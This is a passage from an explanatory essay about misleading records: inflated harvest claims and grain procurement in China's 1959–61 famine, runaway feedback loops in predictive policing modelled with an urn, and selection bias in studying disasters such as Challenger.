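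The table compares the claims, in millions of tonnes, with figures the government published later. Procurement is the grain the state took as tax or bought at fixed prices.

| Year | Harvest claimed | Harvest, later figure | Procurement | Procurement as a share of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 375 | 200 | 59 | 29% |
| 1959 | 270 | 170 | 67 | 40% |
| 1960 | None published | 144 | 51 | 36% |

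In 1957, before the campaign, the state took about 25 per cent of a harvest of 195 million tonnes. In 1959 it took 67 million tonnes, which was 40 per cent of the actual harvest but only 25 per cent of the claimed one, so the burden on the villages looked normal. Even after the state sold some of this grain back to the countryside, the villages had about a quarter less than in 1957. China also exported about 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959.

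When collectors couldn't find the reported grain, officials could blame the peasants for hiding it. Some peasants did hide grain. In early 1959 Zhao Ziyang, then a party leader in Guangdong, reported that a search in one county had uncovered about 35,000 tonnes, and Mao Zedong circulated the report with approval. Anyone who believed the harvest figures could take an empty granary as evidence of theft, when it should have been evidence that the figures were false.

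That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign at a party meeting in Lushan, which gave the party a chance to correct the figures. Mao dismissed him, and the party began to purge people with similar views. In August the government did lower its claim for the 1958 harvest from 375 to 250 million tonnes, but this was still 50 million too high. After the purge, local officials had even more reason not to report bad news.

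Most estimates of deaths in China's 1959–61 famine range from about 15 million to 45 million. Historians and economists agree that government policy was a major cause, but they disagree about how it killed so many people and how much false reporting contributed. In *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang estimated that moving labour and other resources out of farming caused 33 per cent of the fall in grain output, and that excessive procurement, which left peasants too hungry to work well, caused another 28 per cent. Bad weather also reduced the harvest, though researchers disagree about how much.

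Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that the countryside had enough food on average to prevent mass starvation. Death rates were higher in regions that produced more grain per person, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple shortage. They attribute this to procurement targets that the government set in advance and couldn't adjust when the harvest failed.

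Suppose two regions have equal populations and each needs 75 tonnes of grain. The government expects the first to harvest 200 tonnes and sets its quota at 100. It expects the second to harvest 120 and sets its quota at 20. If both harvests are 15 per cent smaller than expected, the first region keeps 70 tonnes and starves, while the second keeps 82, which is more than it needs. Together they have 152 tonnes, slightly more than the 150 they need. This could happen even if every official reported honestly but the reports came too late to change the quotas. In that case, false reports would have made a rigid system worse, but they wouldn't have been the only reason it failed.

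James Kai-sing Kung and Shuo Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found more evidence that ambition mattered. Provinces tended to hand over more grain when their leaders were alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who could still hope for promotion to full membership. This suggests that some officials took too much grain because it helped their careers, whether or not they believed the harvest figures.

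It is also uncertain how far the reports deceived the top leaders. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), Frank Dikötter argues that Mao knew people were starving and kept demanding grain. Critics such as the historian Anthony Garnaut reply that one of Dikötter's most damning quotations, about letting half the people die, was about cancelling industrial projects. If the leaders knew the truth, better statistics alone wouldn't have stopped them. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that a free press and competitive elections prevent famines partly because ignoring one would hurt a government politically.

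### Patrols that follow their own records

A predictive policing program uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Officers then record the crimes they find there, and the program uses the new records to plan later patrols. Police can't record a crime that nobody reports and no officer sees, so the records partly reflect where the program has already sent officers.

Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represented this process by an urn of coloured balls. The urn stands for the crime records of two neighbourhoods, A and B, and each day works as follows:

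1. The program draws a ball at random. Its colour decides which neighbourhood the officers patrol.
2. The program puts the ball back.
3. If the officers find a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the urn starts with ten balls for each neighbourhood. Patrols find a crime on 60 per cent of days in A and on 30 per cent of days in B. If patrols should be proportional to crime, A should receive two thirds of them. The table shows A's approximate share of the balls, ignoring luck. The last column includes the correction Ensign and colleagues proposed.

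| Day | A's share, original rule | A's share, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 83 | 67% | 58% |
| 200 | 75% | 61% |
| 1,950 | 91% | 66% |

Under the original rule, A's share reaches the correct value after about 80 days and then keeps rising. A gains balls faster both because it has more crime and because it receives more patrols, so the program counts the difference in crime twice. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share eventually approaches 100 per cent. If the two neighbourhoods had equal crime rates, the starting balls and early luck would determine the split, and later patrols would not tend to bring it back to half.

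The corrected rule gives less weight to crimes found where the program was already likely to send officers. When officers find a crime in A, the program adds a ball for A only with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and vice versa. If A receives 90 per cent of patrols, it gains an average of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054 balls a day, and B gains 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.027. A gains twice as many balls as B, which matches the ratio of their crime rates. But the rule corrects only for the number of patrols. If officers search more people per patrol in A, they will find more crime there, and the program will record this as a higher crime rate.

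Crime reports from residents also help, because they don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that adding them weakens the runaway effect but doesn't remove it. These reports may be biased too if people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) had already simulated the problem with real records in *To Predict and Serve?*. They ran an algorithm published by researchers connected with PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software, on drug offences that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010. For comparison, they used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use appeared to be spread across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm sent its simulated patrols back to those areas.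 Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

When Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would increase recorded crime by 20 per cent wherever the program sent them, its predictions for those places rose further. But the 20 per cent was an assumption, and no police officer acted on the predictions. PredPol also said it didn't use its program to predict drug offences. Victims often report burglaries and car thefts wherever they happen, so records of those crimes depend less on patrols.

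*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, 2018) reports a field trial in Los Angeles that compared days when officers received a program's predictions with days when they used maps drawn by human analysts. The proportions of people arrested from each racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly. Officers made more arrests in the places the program predicted, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime rate there. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, so they had a stake in the result. Because the analysts relied on similar police records, the trial could show that the program was no worse than existing practice, but not that either was fair.

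The urn model also assumes that officers follow the program's predictions. If they ignore them, the predictions can't create a feedback loop. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that police later recorded. A police captain there said the department had rarely used the predictions, if at all.

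Many of these programs have ended. In 2019, Chicago stopped using its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, citing the cost, after its inspector general had struggled to establish whether the program worked. Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that use only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover programs that only predict where crimes will happen.

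### What disasters leave out

Historians chose to study Challenger and the Great Leap Forward because both ended in disaster, which makes it hard to judge from them how dangerous the same habits are elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 organisations relax a safety limit and 10 have a disaster, while another 1,000 keep the limit and two have one. Someone who studied only the disasters would find that 10 of the 12 organisations had relaxed the limit, but would miss the 990 that relaxed it without a disaster.

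NASA's own records show that the O-rings would have been hard to single out in advance. According to Vaughan, more than 700 other shuttle parts were in the same risk category, and most never caused an accident. Hindsight also influenced which witnesses the Commission heard. Of the fifteen working engineers who joined the discussion the night before the launch, investigators called the seven who had opposed launching to testify, and none of those in favour.

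Several causes also acted together in each case. Challenger had a poor joint, a cold morning and a demanding launch schedule, and nobody can repeat the flight on a warm day to see which of them mattered most. Comparisons within a case can help. NASA's software and booster teams worked for the same agency under similar pressure, but only the software team had independent testers looking for its errors. Even this comparison is imperfect, because testers can run a program thousands of times on the ground, while a full-size booster is expensive to fire even once.
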